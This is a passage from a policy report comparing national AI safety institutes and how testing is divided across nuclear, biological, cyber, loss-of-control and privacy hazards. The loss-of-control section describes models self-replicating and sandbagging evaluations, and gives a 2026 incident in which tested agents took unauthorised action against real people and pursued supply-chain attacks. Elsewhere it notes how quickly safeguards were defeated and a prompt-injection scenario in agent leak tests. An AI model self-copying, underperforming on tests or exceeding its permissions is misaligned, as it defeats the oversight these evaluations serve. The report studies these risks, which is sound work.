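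South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics and telecommunications research institute. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* described plans for policy, evaluation and technology divisions. Its *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* reported that the institute started with eight people from ETRI, expected to have 18 by January 2025, and hoped to reach about 30. Observers already thought the institute was short of staff because it was part of ETRI.

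Almost two years later, the evaluation office employed seven people, six to test models and one to handle law and standards. They had five servers with graphics processors, the chips that run large AI models, and rented two of these servers from a commercial cloud company. Lee's office doubted that the servers were enough to test models with trillions of parameters. The institute's budget for 2026 was 8.9 billion won, or roughly $6 million. The science ministry's spending plans for 2027 suggest that safety is a lower priority than performance. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI Safety Budget 224 Times Smaller*, reported less than 30 billion won for AI safety and trust, against more than 6 trillion for performance and infrastructure.

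The institute has only six testers, but its director, Kim Myung-joo, said in an interview with Kim Dong-won, *AI Risks Are Only Beginning* (2026), that it had evaluated the models in the government's programme to build South Korean foundation models. It had also helped assess AI systems before the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly used them, and had studied the safety of AI agents with a research body from Singapore. The director wants private firms with particular skills to do more of the work, because testing whether a model helps make dangerous chemicals requires different knowledge from testing whether it makes teenagers dependent on it. If that happens, the hosted institute will take on some features of a federation.

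South Korea's institute is the only one in this group with its own article in a statute. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that the act, which parliament passed in December 2024, called on the science minister to provide for an AI Safety Institute to study risks and support cooperation. The government had opened one a month earlier. The institute is the subject of Article 12 in the current text, which KLRI (2026) publishes in English. This legal basis has not guaranteed it many staff. ITIF, an American technology think tank, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that lawmakers should amend the article so that the institute could test AI systems already in use in high-impact fields, track failures and publish its findings.

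In 2024 Singapore's government chose the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already studied technology for trustworthy computing, as its safety institute. The Carnegie essay treats this as a different type from Britain's directorate and the United States' focus on standards. A university can hire researchers and publish quickly, but it has no built-in access to government secrets.

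The Canadian AI Safety Institute divides its research by who sets the questions. The government launched it in November 2024, housed it in the industry department and promised C$50 million over five years. Under the launch plan, the National Research Council, the federal research laboratory, would run projects on the government's own priorities, while CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists across the country, would run an open programme in which researchers propose the questions. This split lets ministers get an answer to an urgent question without taking over the academic programme. However, a CIFAR researcher who finds a worrying behaviour in a model may have no way to learn whether the National Research Council has already tested for it. The launch plan is again the main evidence, and it does not show how the two halves work together.

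### The institutes side by side

The table combines the institutes' own descriptions with the staff and budget figures from Lee's office. The amounts in won allow a rough comparison, but the Japanese figure may include spending outside the institute. A dash means no figure was available.

| Country | Host or leader | Main partners | Who tests | Who researches | Legal basis | Budget and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
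| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | NCSC, Dstl, Home Office, LASR | Own staff | Own staff and grant holders | Government decision | 121.6bn won; about 200 staff |
| Australia | Industry department | Existing regulators | Own staff (planned) | – | Government decision | A$29.9m |
| France | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | ANSSI, Inria, LNE, PEReN | Members | Members | Government decision | – |
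| India | IndiaAI Mission | Universities, laboratories, companies | Partner cells (planned) | Partner cells (planned) | Government programme | – |
| Japan | IPA | 12 ministries and agencies, four research bodies | Evaluation team, according to its chart | AIST, NICT, NII, RIKEN | Government strategy | Over 80bn won; 31 staff, target of 60 |
| South Korea | ETRI | Companies and universities | Six technical evaluators | Own staff | AI Basic Act, Article 12 | 8.9bn won |
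| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | Government agencies | University centre | University centre | Government designation | – |
| Canada | Industry department | National Research Council, CIFAR | National Research Council, for government projects | Both partners | Government programme | C$50m over five years |

### Which form works better

If a Chinese company released a large open-weight model, UK AISI could download it, and the team that tested the last one could start with the same methods. In France, someone would first have to decide whether ANSSI, LNE or both should test it, and each would have to take staff off other work. South Korea has a single body for the job, but its six testers would also have to put other work aside, and their servers might not be able to run the model properly. The British institute would probably finish first, partly because of how it is organised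 and partly because of its funding, so a well-funded federation might well be faster than a poorly funded institute.

The ranking of these options changes when a government is starting from nothing. A federation or a research host is then a sensible way to begin because it can use existing staff, while a strong institute has to hire specialists whom AI companies also want. France could use LNE's experienced staff on the first day, and ETRI lent South Korea enough people to open an office. The arrangement becomes a handicap if the work outgrows the borrowed staff, as seems to have happened in South Korea.

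For closed models, permission matters more than staff. Kim Myung-joo, the director of the South Korean institute, said it still has to solve the problem of getting access to unreleased models. Companies do not grant access just because testers want it, Kim explained, and South Korea would need both diplomacy and new rules to get it. UK AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and ministers said in October that it was testing the latest generation of models after working with leading developers and the American government. Eight institutes are too few to show whether the strong-institute form helped UK AISI get this access, because there are other possible causes. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and UK AISI started a year before the South Korean institute and can offer companies more skilled testing.

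A small institute may do better to focus on models that large foreign testers neglect. South Korea's institute has assessed domestic models, whose developers have more reason to cooperate, and it studies how AI systems behave in Korean. Safety results can differ between English and Korean, so a good British result would not be enough for a Korean user. The institute's director also hopes that other countries will accept its results, which would spare companies repeating similar tests and give them a reason to hand over their models.

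Testers can reach secret knowledge more easily in a federation that includes the people who hold it. INESIA is led by a national security office and includes the national cybersecurity agency, so on paper it is closer to such knowledge than any university could be. UK AISI has to arrange access through partnerships with the NCSC, Dstl and LASR, though these have produced visible joint work. In Japan, the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defence ministry belong to the council above the institute. However, membership of a council does not give the testers clearance, and a secret briefing for senior officials will not help a researcher write a better test. Hosts such as Nanyang Technological University, which publish openly and employ international staff, are in the weakest position to get secret knowledge. Canada's division of the work could help, because the National Research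 Council can take on sensitive projects that would not fit CIFAR's open programme.

The British form is most vulnerable when a single minister or department has an agenda. When the government renamed UK AISI, it also announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Burnham then moved the institute to the Cabinet Office in a reorganisation that took effect by announcement. That department is now responsible both for testing advanced AI and for getting the civil service to use more of it, so an official who wants faster adoption and a scientist with a worrying result may work for the same minister. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become vice-chair of the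 institute and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, whose purpose includes pursuing AI's opportunities for growth.

Being close to power can also help a tester get a warning heard. On 30 November the institute's directors addressed the prime minister directly and in public in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). A researcher in one of India's partner cells would have a much less direct route to India's prime minister.

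A federation should be harder to redirect, because its members have other duties and some answer to different ministries. A minister who wanted INESIA to stop studying a subject could not easily stop LNE from measuring it. Japan's council may protect J-AISI similarly, but its twelve ministries and agencies could also agree only on what none of them opposes, and voluntary guides are easier to agree on than critical test results. J-AISI contrasts this collaboration with Britain's choice to put policy and technical decisions in one ministry, and notes that such differences in structure make coordination between countries harder.

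A research host protects a safety institute less than the scientific setting suggests, because whoever controls the institute's hiring and money can still limit its work. Lee argues that ETRI's control makes it hard for the South Korean institute to recruit specialists and test independently. The proposed remedy is to amend the AI Basic Act to give the institute its own budget and power over appointments. This would make the institute more like the British one, but with a legal protection that the British one lacks.

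## Division by hazard: nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks

A government's AI institute cannot properly run every test itself, whatever form it takes. Without access to the classified answers to questions about weapon design, nobody can tell whether a model has worked out something dangerous or is confidently wrong. Other tests need a laboratory with staff who can keep volunteers safe, or computers the government has approved for classified data.

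Different agencies meet these conditions for different hazards, which is the main argument for dividing the work by hazard. The division works less well for dangers that concern two agencies or none.

### Nuclear weapons

American law protects information about nuclear weapons more strictly than most other secrets. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design and manufacture of these weapons is "restricted data" unless the government has released it. The government reads this to cover even ideas that a private person works out without seeing a secret document. An AI company that asked its own model hard questions about weapon design could not tell whether the answers were right, and if they were, the company might be storing nuclear secrets.

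In 2024 Biden left nuclear risk to the Energy Department and its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, rather than to CAISI. The department was to build a permanent test system that could run open and secret tests, using restricted data and secret information about real threats. The system would include automated question sets, which the department would update regularly, and an interface for experts to question a model themselves. It also had to be able to receive models quickly, including open-weight ones.

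In its yearly report to the President, the department was to recommend any corrective action, including steps to stop restricted data from leaking. The NNSA would therefore both judge how dangerous a model was and guard its own secrets. These aims are usually compatible, but an agency worried about leaks has little reason to publish how it tests.

The NNSA had started testing models before the memorandum. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024 and had moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Neither organization seems to have published how much nuclear knowledge the models had.

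The partnership did produce one public result. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier it had built with the NNSA and the department's laboratories, a program that sorts conversations into categories to spot people seeking help with nuclear weapons. The NNSA could not hand over secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so the NNSA drew up a list of warning signs at a level of secrecy low enough to share. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on artificial prompts it had generated, some concerning and some harmless. NNSA staff checked the results, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported more than 300 prompts.

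The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its verdicts were right overall. All its errors were therefore misses. Because it missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts and was wrong on 3.8% of all prompts, about 73% of the prompts were concerning (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations would still have about a 9% chance of flagging none of 80.

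Almost all real traffic is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms matters. Suppose ten conversations in a million are concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag nine or ten concerning conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. Anthropic saw false alarms in use when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. A further step, which reviewed flagged conversations together, showed that these were harmless. The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team, who did not know it was running.

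A classifier of this kind screens users' questions but does not measure the model's knowledge, so it cannot replace the NNSA's tests, which depend on good relations with the developer. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered agencies to stop working with Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic, and it is unclear what has become of the nuclear work. When only one agency can test for a hazard, a political dispute with a developer can leave no agency to test that developer's models for it.

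### Chemical and biological weapons

The United States has no equivalent of the NNSA for biology or chemistry. The NNSA employs weapon designers because the country keeps a nuclear arsenal, whereas President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and the country finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2023. The remaining experts work for health agencies, military laboratories, universities and companies. In 2024 Biden divided the work among six bodies:

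| Body | Main part in the chemical and biological work |
|---|---|
| CAISI | Run open tests before release and tell developers how to measure the risk |
| Energy Department | Supply experts and secure facilities for secret tests, starting with a pilot project |
| Department of Homeland Security | Judge whether proposed secret tests were feasible, interpret results and advise on remedies |
| Defence department | Advise on the plan for secret tests and support defensive uses of AI |
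| Department of Health and Human Services | Support defensive uses of AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| National Science Foundation | Bring researchers and publishers together to agree on safe ways to publish models and data |

Homeland Security and the Energy Department wrote a plan with CAISI under which Homeland Security would interpret tests done in the Energy Department's facilities. The health department employs many of the government's infectious disease experts but had no named role in the secret tests, although its National Institutes of Health soon joined TRAINS.

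The Energy Department described its own role more broadly than the memorandum did. A day after Biden signed the memorandum, the department's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) announced that it would "coordinate across the U.S. government" on chemical and biological assessments. Biden had assigned that job to three bodies jointly. If they had disagreed about whether a test was too risky to run, the White House would presumably have had to decide.

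The planners also had to consider how the tests would look to other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development of biological weapons but allows defensive research, and the same experiment can serve either purpose. A secret government project to test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous microbe looks much like an attempt to make one. Biden asked for "proper safeguards" against this misunderstanding but did not specify any. One obvious safeguard is to use harmless substitutes. Publishing the test design would also help, though the design of a secret test can be published only in part. The plan does not appear to be public.

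A study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, shows how a harmless substitute can work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling the material needed to make them. Biological materials and equipment are much more common, so a lack of skill is one of the main barriers to misuse. The researchers therefore measured what people could do in a laboratory.

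Ten employees who had never done hands-on laboratory work were split randomly into two groups. Five could use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet. Their task, which took about three days, was to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. An instrument then checked for the product. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. Most of the failures came on the second day. Three of the five people in the ChatGPT group completed that day's work, compared with one of the four who remained in the other group.

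Ten people are too few to show whether ChatGPT helped. If it made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group 26% of the time. Supervisors also helped people who were stuck, which makes the groups harder to compare. The results may not apply to models newer than o1, which dates from 2024.

Romero-Severson and colleagues call the study a pilot and recommend that later ones focus on how uplift happens rather than on statistical significance. They also suggest dividing a task into independent parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next. In their study, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept giving instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, and o1's long answers slowed people down. Such details can help in designing safeguards, but a government deciding how much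 to worry about a model still needs an estimate of the size of the uplift.

The 2025 trial by Active Site was much larger, with 153 novices, though it was not a government study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of the novices with language models finished the central tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The wrong advice that Rodriguez and colleagues found limits what this result shows about current models.

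The effect is much clearer when people work only at a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

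UK AISI found a similar effect on written plans. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with a group that used the internet alone. Odds differ from probability, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% in the group with the model.

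A tester with only computers would therefore probably rate biological risk higher than one with a laboratory, and both could be right about what they measured. The 2024 plan allowed for both kinds of evidence, because CAISI could set questions and the Energy Department had laboratories.

Studies of novices also leave out people who already have some training. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support biological weapons development. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, notes that experts in a neighbouring field may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts have laboratory skills that beginners lack, so a trial that recruits only beginners may miss the more realistic danger.

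Britain has a simpler arrangement for testing models. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) says the institute's chemical and biological team assesses models and shares the findings with AI companies, British officials and allied governments. The new AI Biosecurity Lab seems unlikely to take over this work. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Its partners include the agencies for human health, animal health and defence science.

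### Cyber attacks

Hacking is the easiest of these hazards to test. A tester can build a copy of a computer network and see how far the model gets in attacking it. The test needs no laboratory, and many software weaknesses are public knowledge, so a civilian institute can produce valid results.

An intelligence agency can contribute its knowledge of secret vulnerabilities and the defences of real networks. Its knowledge of foreign hackers also helps in judging uplift, the extra capability a model gives an attacker. A model that can do only what hostile governments already do adds little to the danger from them, but it might add a good deal to the danger from ordinary criminals, whom a civilian agency or the police may understand better.

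UK AISI tests whether AI models can carry out long attacks on cyber ranges, which are practice networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, one simulating a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Performance rose by a similar amount each time the institute multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, and it found no plateau.

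In December 2025, UK AISI reported that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. Five months later, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both ranges. The new version finished the company attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial attack in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company attack in three of ten.

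The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access, so these results do not show how it would perform against an actively defended target. The institute is adding active defences to its ranges. An agency that protects government systems could help make those defences realistic.

In February 2026 UK AISI revised the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, from eight months to 4.7 months. At the new rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year rather than about 2.8-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The institute could no longer measure these two models precisely because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of those. Developers have released stronger models since, so the results from May are best read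 as a minimum.

In the United States, the line between open civilian tests and secret specialist ones had begun to blur by May 2026. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that month that CAISI would oversee tests of the three companies' models in classified environments. A month later, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the NSA its secret threshold, which is based on hacking ability alone. The order assigns no tests for nuclear, chemical or biological risk, though the law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks similar mechanisms could emerge for those hazards. Perhaps cyber came first partly because governments can measure it most easily, so its priority may not mean that it is the most dangerous hazard.

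### Loss of human control

Loss of control means an AI system acts in ways people do not want and cannot stop. Nuclear and cyber agencies existed long before advanced AI, but no agency had reason to study this danger, so none was an obvious choice to test for it. In 2024 Biden put "system autonomy" on CAISI's list of open tests but named no specialist agency to run secret tests of it. The order of June 2026 does not mention loss of control.

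UK AISI treats loss of control as a separate subject. It tests, for example, whether a model has the skills to copy itself onto other computers without permission. On 11 tasks that test these skills, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified, so success on them does not prove that a model could do the same outside a test.

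The institute also studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Some models did this when researchers told them to, but by December 2025 there was no evidence of models attempting it spontaneously. Detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complicated task. Sandbagging would make the tests for every other hazard unreliable, since a biology tester who received deliberately poor answers would report that the model was safe. An agency with thorough expertise in its own hazard may therefore still need help from people who study how models behave during tests.

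In July 2026 a British cyber test turned into a control failure. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was running a routine evaluation in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems. The agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

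A cyber agency might have recorded this as a sign of strong hacking ability and a lapse in its own security. UK AISI had staff who could also ask why the agents had done it. *Updates on AISI's work* lists an October study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which is an attack through software or services the target relies on. In September the institute had also reported simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did similar things more often than earlier OpenAI models. Having several kinds of tester in one institute made this follow-up easier, though it had not prevented the incident.

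### A danger that spans two hazards

Suppose a model is good at both biology and hacking. Someone wants to carry out a biological attack but lacks information that a research organisation keeps on its private network. The biology tester assumes that the information will stay private. The cyber tester expects that a break-in there would cost money and cause embarrassment, but no deaths. Each assumption is reasonable unless the same model helps the attacker steal the information and then use it.

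Some invented numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose the attack requires a break-in and then biological work. Each step has a 5% chance of success without the model and a 50% chance with it. The government considers an overall chance of success above 5% unacceptable.

| Who makes the estimate | Break-in | Biological work | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses the model | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
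| Biology tester, who ignores help with hacking | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Cyber tester, who ignores help with biology | 50% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Someone who considers both | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each tester finds that the model makes the attack ten times as likely, and each passes it because 2.5% is below the limit. The true increase across both steps is a hundredfold. This calculation assumes that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the other, and it leaves out further obstacles that a real attack would face. But repeating either test more carefully would not correct the testers' error.

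Some tests do combine these skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026) sets AI agents tasks that require both biology and software expertise, and the leading models match or exceed human experts. In one check outside the benchmark, an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA. UK AISI and the research organisation SecureBio have built a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialised biological AI tools from limited published information. Developers sometimes withhold such tools to prevent misuse, and a model that can rebuild them weakens that protection. A test of biological knowledge alone or an ordinary coding test could miss this ability.

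Under the 2024 plan, CAISI was the body most likely to notice a danger that combined biology and cyber capabilities, because it ran open tests in both fields and was to receive the other agencies' results. But it would have had to look for such a danger deliberately. The American order of June 2026 makes it more likely that one will be missed, since a model with good but not outstanding hacking skill would fall below the NSA's threshold however capable it was in biology. CAISI's voluntary tests might still catch it. UK AISI has its biology and cyber teams in one institute, which helps only if they plan tests together.

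No government can test every combination of hazards. Five hazards (nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and loss of control) make ten pairs and 16 larger combinations. It seems sensible to start with the pairs that include cyber or loss of control, because hacking and the ability to act without supervision can help with almost any kind of attack.

### Combining the findings

The simplest overall rating for a model is the rating of its worst hazard. A model rated "high" for cyber and "low" for everything else would then be high-risk. This is better than an average, in which several good results could hide a terrible one. But it fails in the example above, where both ratings are acceptable and the combination is not.

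A better method starts with complete scenarios. The lead agency describes how an attack might happen and breaks it into steps. Each specialist agency estimates how difficult the steps in its own field are, with and without the model, and records its assumptions about the other steps. The lead agency then checks whether any agency's findings contradict another's assumptions, and orders a joint test if they do. In the example, comparing the reports would show that the cyber result contradicts the biology tester's belief that the private network is safe.

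Agencies can compare their results only if they tested the same version of a model under the same conditions. UK AISI got stronger cyber results from a newer version of Mythos Preview than from the version it had tested shortly before, so two agencies with different versions could disagree without either making a mistake. Agencies that set different limits on computing would also produce figures that look comparable but aren't. UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, on its shorter tasks but allows up to 100 million on its cyber ranges.

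Safeguards also differ by hazard. UK AISI needed ten minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. It generally found safeguards against other kinds of harmful request much easier to defeat. A single overall verdict could therefore hide the fact that a model has good safeguards against biological misuse but weak ones against hacking. A biological filter might also miss a request that combines the two if it looks like an ordinary programming question.

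Test results are hard to compare even within one hazard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that AI developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk. Government agencies could easily have the same problem, so they would need to agree on a few common rules before testing. They could still choose their own questions, which would preserve some of the independence that makes a second test useful.

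Secrecy makes the exercise harder but still possible. The NNSA gave Anthropic a usable list of warning signs without revealing the secrets behind it, and an agency could report a risk level and its main assumptions in the same way. The lead agency would still need some staff with security clearances to question those assumptions.

Multiplying uncertain numbers makes the final estimate even more uncertain. If the chance of success at each of two steps is between 25% and 75%, the chance for the whole attack is between about 6% and 56%. An official who received only the midpoint would have a false sense of precision. With the range and the assumption that affects it most, the official could decide what to test next.

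In the 2024 plan, Biden did not ask any agency to give a model a single overall rating. The President would have received CAISI's yearly report and a separate report on nuclear risk, and White House staff would have had to interpret the two together.

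## Privacy authorities and other sector regulators

Governments usually ask AI institutes and security agencies to test for hazards that belong to the model itself, and leave harms that depend on its use to sector regulators. Every copy of a model contains the same knowledge of nerve agents, so one laboratory's test is informative about all of them. The harm from a wrong drug dose, however, depends on where the model is used, because the same mistake is harmless in a quiz but may kill a patient in a hospital.

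Some privacy risks come from the model itself, and others depend on how it is used. A model can repeat personal details from its training text to any user. An agent can also leak details that someone gives it for a task, such as those in a patient's file, and that risk depends on which files and tools it can access.

### Testing for memorised text

A basic extraction test gives the model ordinary prompts, collects anything that looks like personal data, and checks it against the training text. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) ran this test on GPT-J-6B, an old open-weight model whose training text included emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers prompted it 5,000 times with an empty email header. The replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron collection, averaged over three runs, or about one for every 13 prompts. The check against the training text was necessary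 because a model continuing the words "please send an email to" will almost always write something that looks like an address.

A control group shows how many matches are lucky guesses. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested a model after further training on some of the Enron emails. With the most effective prompting method, the model reproduced 6.33% of the email addresses in those emails, but only 0.11% of the addresses in emails left out of that training. For phone numbers, the figures were 4.56% and 0.05%. The result also depends on how much an attacker already knows. In a separate test, more than doubling the surrounding text given to the model raised the share of passages it reproduced word for word from 0.14% to 0.90%.

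Commercial models memorise text too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) obtained long, nearly word-for-word passages of the first Harry Potter novel from four of them. The longest passage from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words, and the longest from GPT-4.1 was 821 words. Developers have since released newer models. These figures are also a poor guide to how often a chatbot would repeat a private person's address that appeared online once, because a famous novel appears online many times and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

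A model can leak personal information without reproducing any training text. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in the training data. This can work because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guide from the French privacy authority CNIL, gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from pollution and patients' medical histories. An attacker might use its prediction scores to learn whether a particular patient has the disease. CNIL recommends trying easy attacks before difficult ones, and warns that a model that resists one type may not resist another. A quick test can prove that a model has memorised something if it produces training text, but it can't rule out memorisation.

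### Testing what an agent gives away

Testers check agents for leaks by planting invented secrets. A tester could build a mock office with an email account and personnel files, put a made-up diagnosis in one employee's file, and ask the agent to arrange that employee's return to work with a manager. The agent needs the return date but has no reason to mention the diagnosis. Afterwards, a program searches every email, web request and saved document for the diagnosis, and a person looks for paraphrases. In a harder version, an incoming email contains a hidden instruction to forward the file to an outside address. AI institutes from several countries have jointly tested agents for leaks.

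A test result with no leaks is easy to overrate. If an agent leaks information in 1% of tasks, there is about a 5% chance that 300 tests will show no leaks (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An organisation that gave this agent 2,000 similar tasks a day would have about 20 leaks a day.

The result also applies only to the setup the tester used. In the summer of 2026 Kim Byoung-pil, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI agents. The organisations commonly required a person to approve payments, changes to personal data and transfers to outsiders. In some cases a separate permission system, rather than the model, controlled access to personal data. A test of the model alone would miss these protections. It would also be a poor guide to an organisation that had given its agent access to everything.

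Extraction tests and agent tests both miss a further danger. Biden noted in the 2024 memorandum that AI systems had found information in redacted or anonymised documents. He told the defence department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to consider what this meant for their own anonymisation standards.

### Who has the mandate

Under the 2024 American plan, CAISI had to test for privacy risks only "as appropriate", and Biden left privacy off the list of dangers to look for in the first two models. The United States has no general data protection authority that could have done this testing. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that mislead customers about their data, and some states have privacy laws.

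Every EU country has a data protection authority with binding powers, and these authorities agree on common positions through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The answer affects whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to the finished model. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data about anyone in the training data directly from the model is "insignificant", and so is the chance of obtaining it through questions, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

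The EDPB expects authorities to review the developer's documentation, and CNIL expects developers to run most of the tests. This makes practical sense because the developer has the training data, and without it a tester cannot reliably tell a real address from an invented one. But the developer also chooses which attacks to run and benefits if they fail.

A privacy authority could demand the training data, since the GDPR gives it the right to access information it needs for an investigation. Few authorities have staff who could then attack an advanced model. AI institutes have the staff but usually no right to see the training data. A joint test would solve both problems, but developers might then be less willing to cooperate voluntarily with the institute.

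France is working on a partial solution. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a shared software library for privacy tests. PEReN, the government's data specialists, does most of the development. The cybersecurity agency ANSSI contributes its knowledge of attacks, a research project provides scientific leadership, and CNIL steers the work and supplies the legal framework. CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited companies and public bodies to volunteer to try the library on their own models from April 2026, with publication planned for the autumn. A standard set of attacks should make results easier to compare and make it harder for a developer to choose only weak attacks, but CNIL would still rely on the developer to run them properly.

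No authority can give a model a single privacy verdict that holds wherever the model is used. According to the EDPB's opinion on AI models, a public model may need stronger tests than one that only a company's employees can use. In July 2026 the board published draft guidelines that apply similar reasoning to all anonymisation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. The final guidelines will replace 2014 guidance that the opinion partly relies on, so the standard for testing models may change again.

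### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 and continued to investigate OpenAI afterwards. On 2 November 2024 it fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Garante made four findings, none of which required testing what the model had memorised: OpenAI had started training its models without first showing a legal basis, had informed people poorly, had no system for checking users' ages, and had failed to report a data breach.

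A Rome court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had authority over the case. Under the GDPR, a company that handles data across several EU countries normally deals with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU office. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. The Garante opened its penalty proceedings in January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The court ruled that the unfinished case should then have gone to the Irish authority.

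The Garante had sent Ireland its files on continuing violations, and argued that it could still punish completed ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that the question of moving a case arose "mainly" with continuing violations, and took "mainly" to mean that completed ones could move too. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning about which regulator had authority unpersuasive and suggests that the EU's Court of Justice may have to consider the question.

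The judgment did not clear OpenAI, but according to the trade publication PPC Land, it removed Europe's only GDPR fine over the launch of a generative AI product. As lead authority in such cases, Ireland has much more power than the lead agency in the American plan, because it can make binding decisions under the GDPR. Having a lead authority spares companies many parallel investigations, but when that authority is slow, the others have only limited ways to act alone.

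### South Korea's privacy commission

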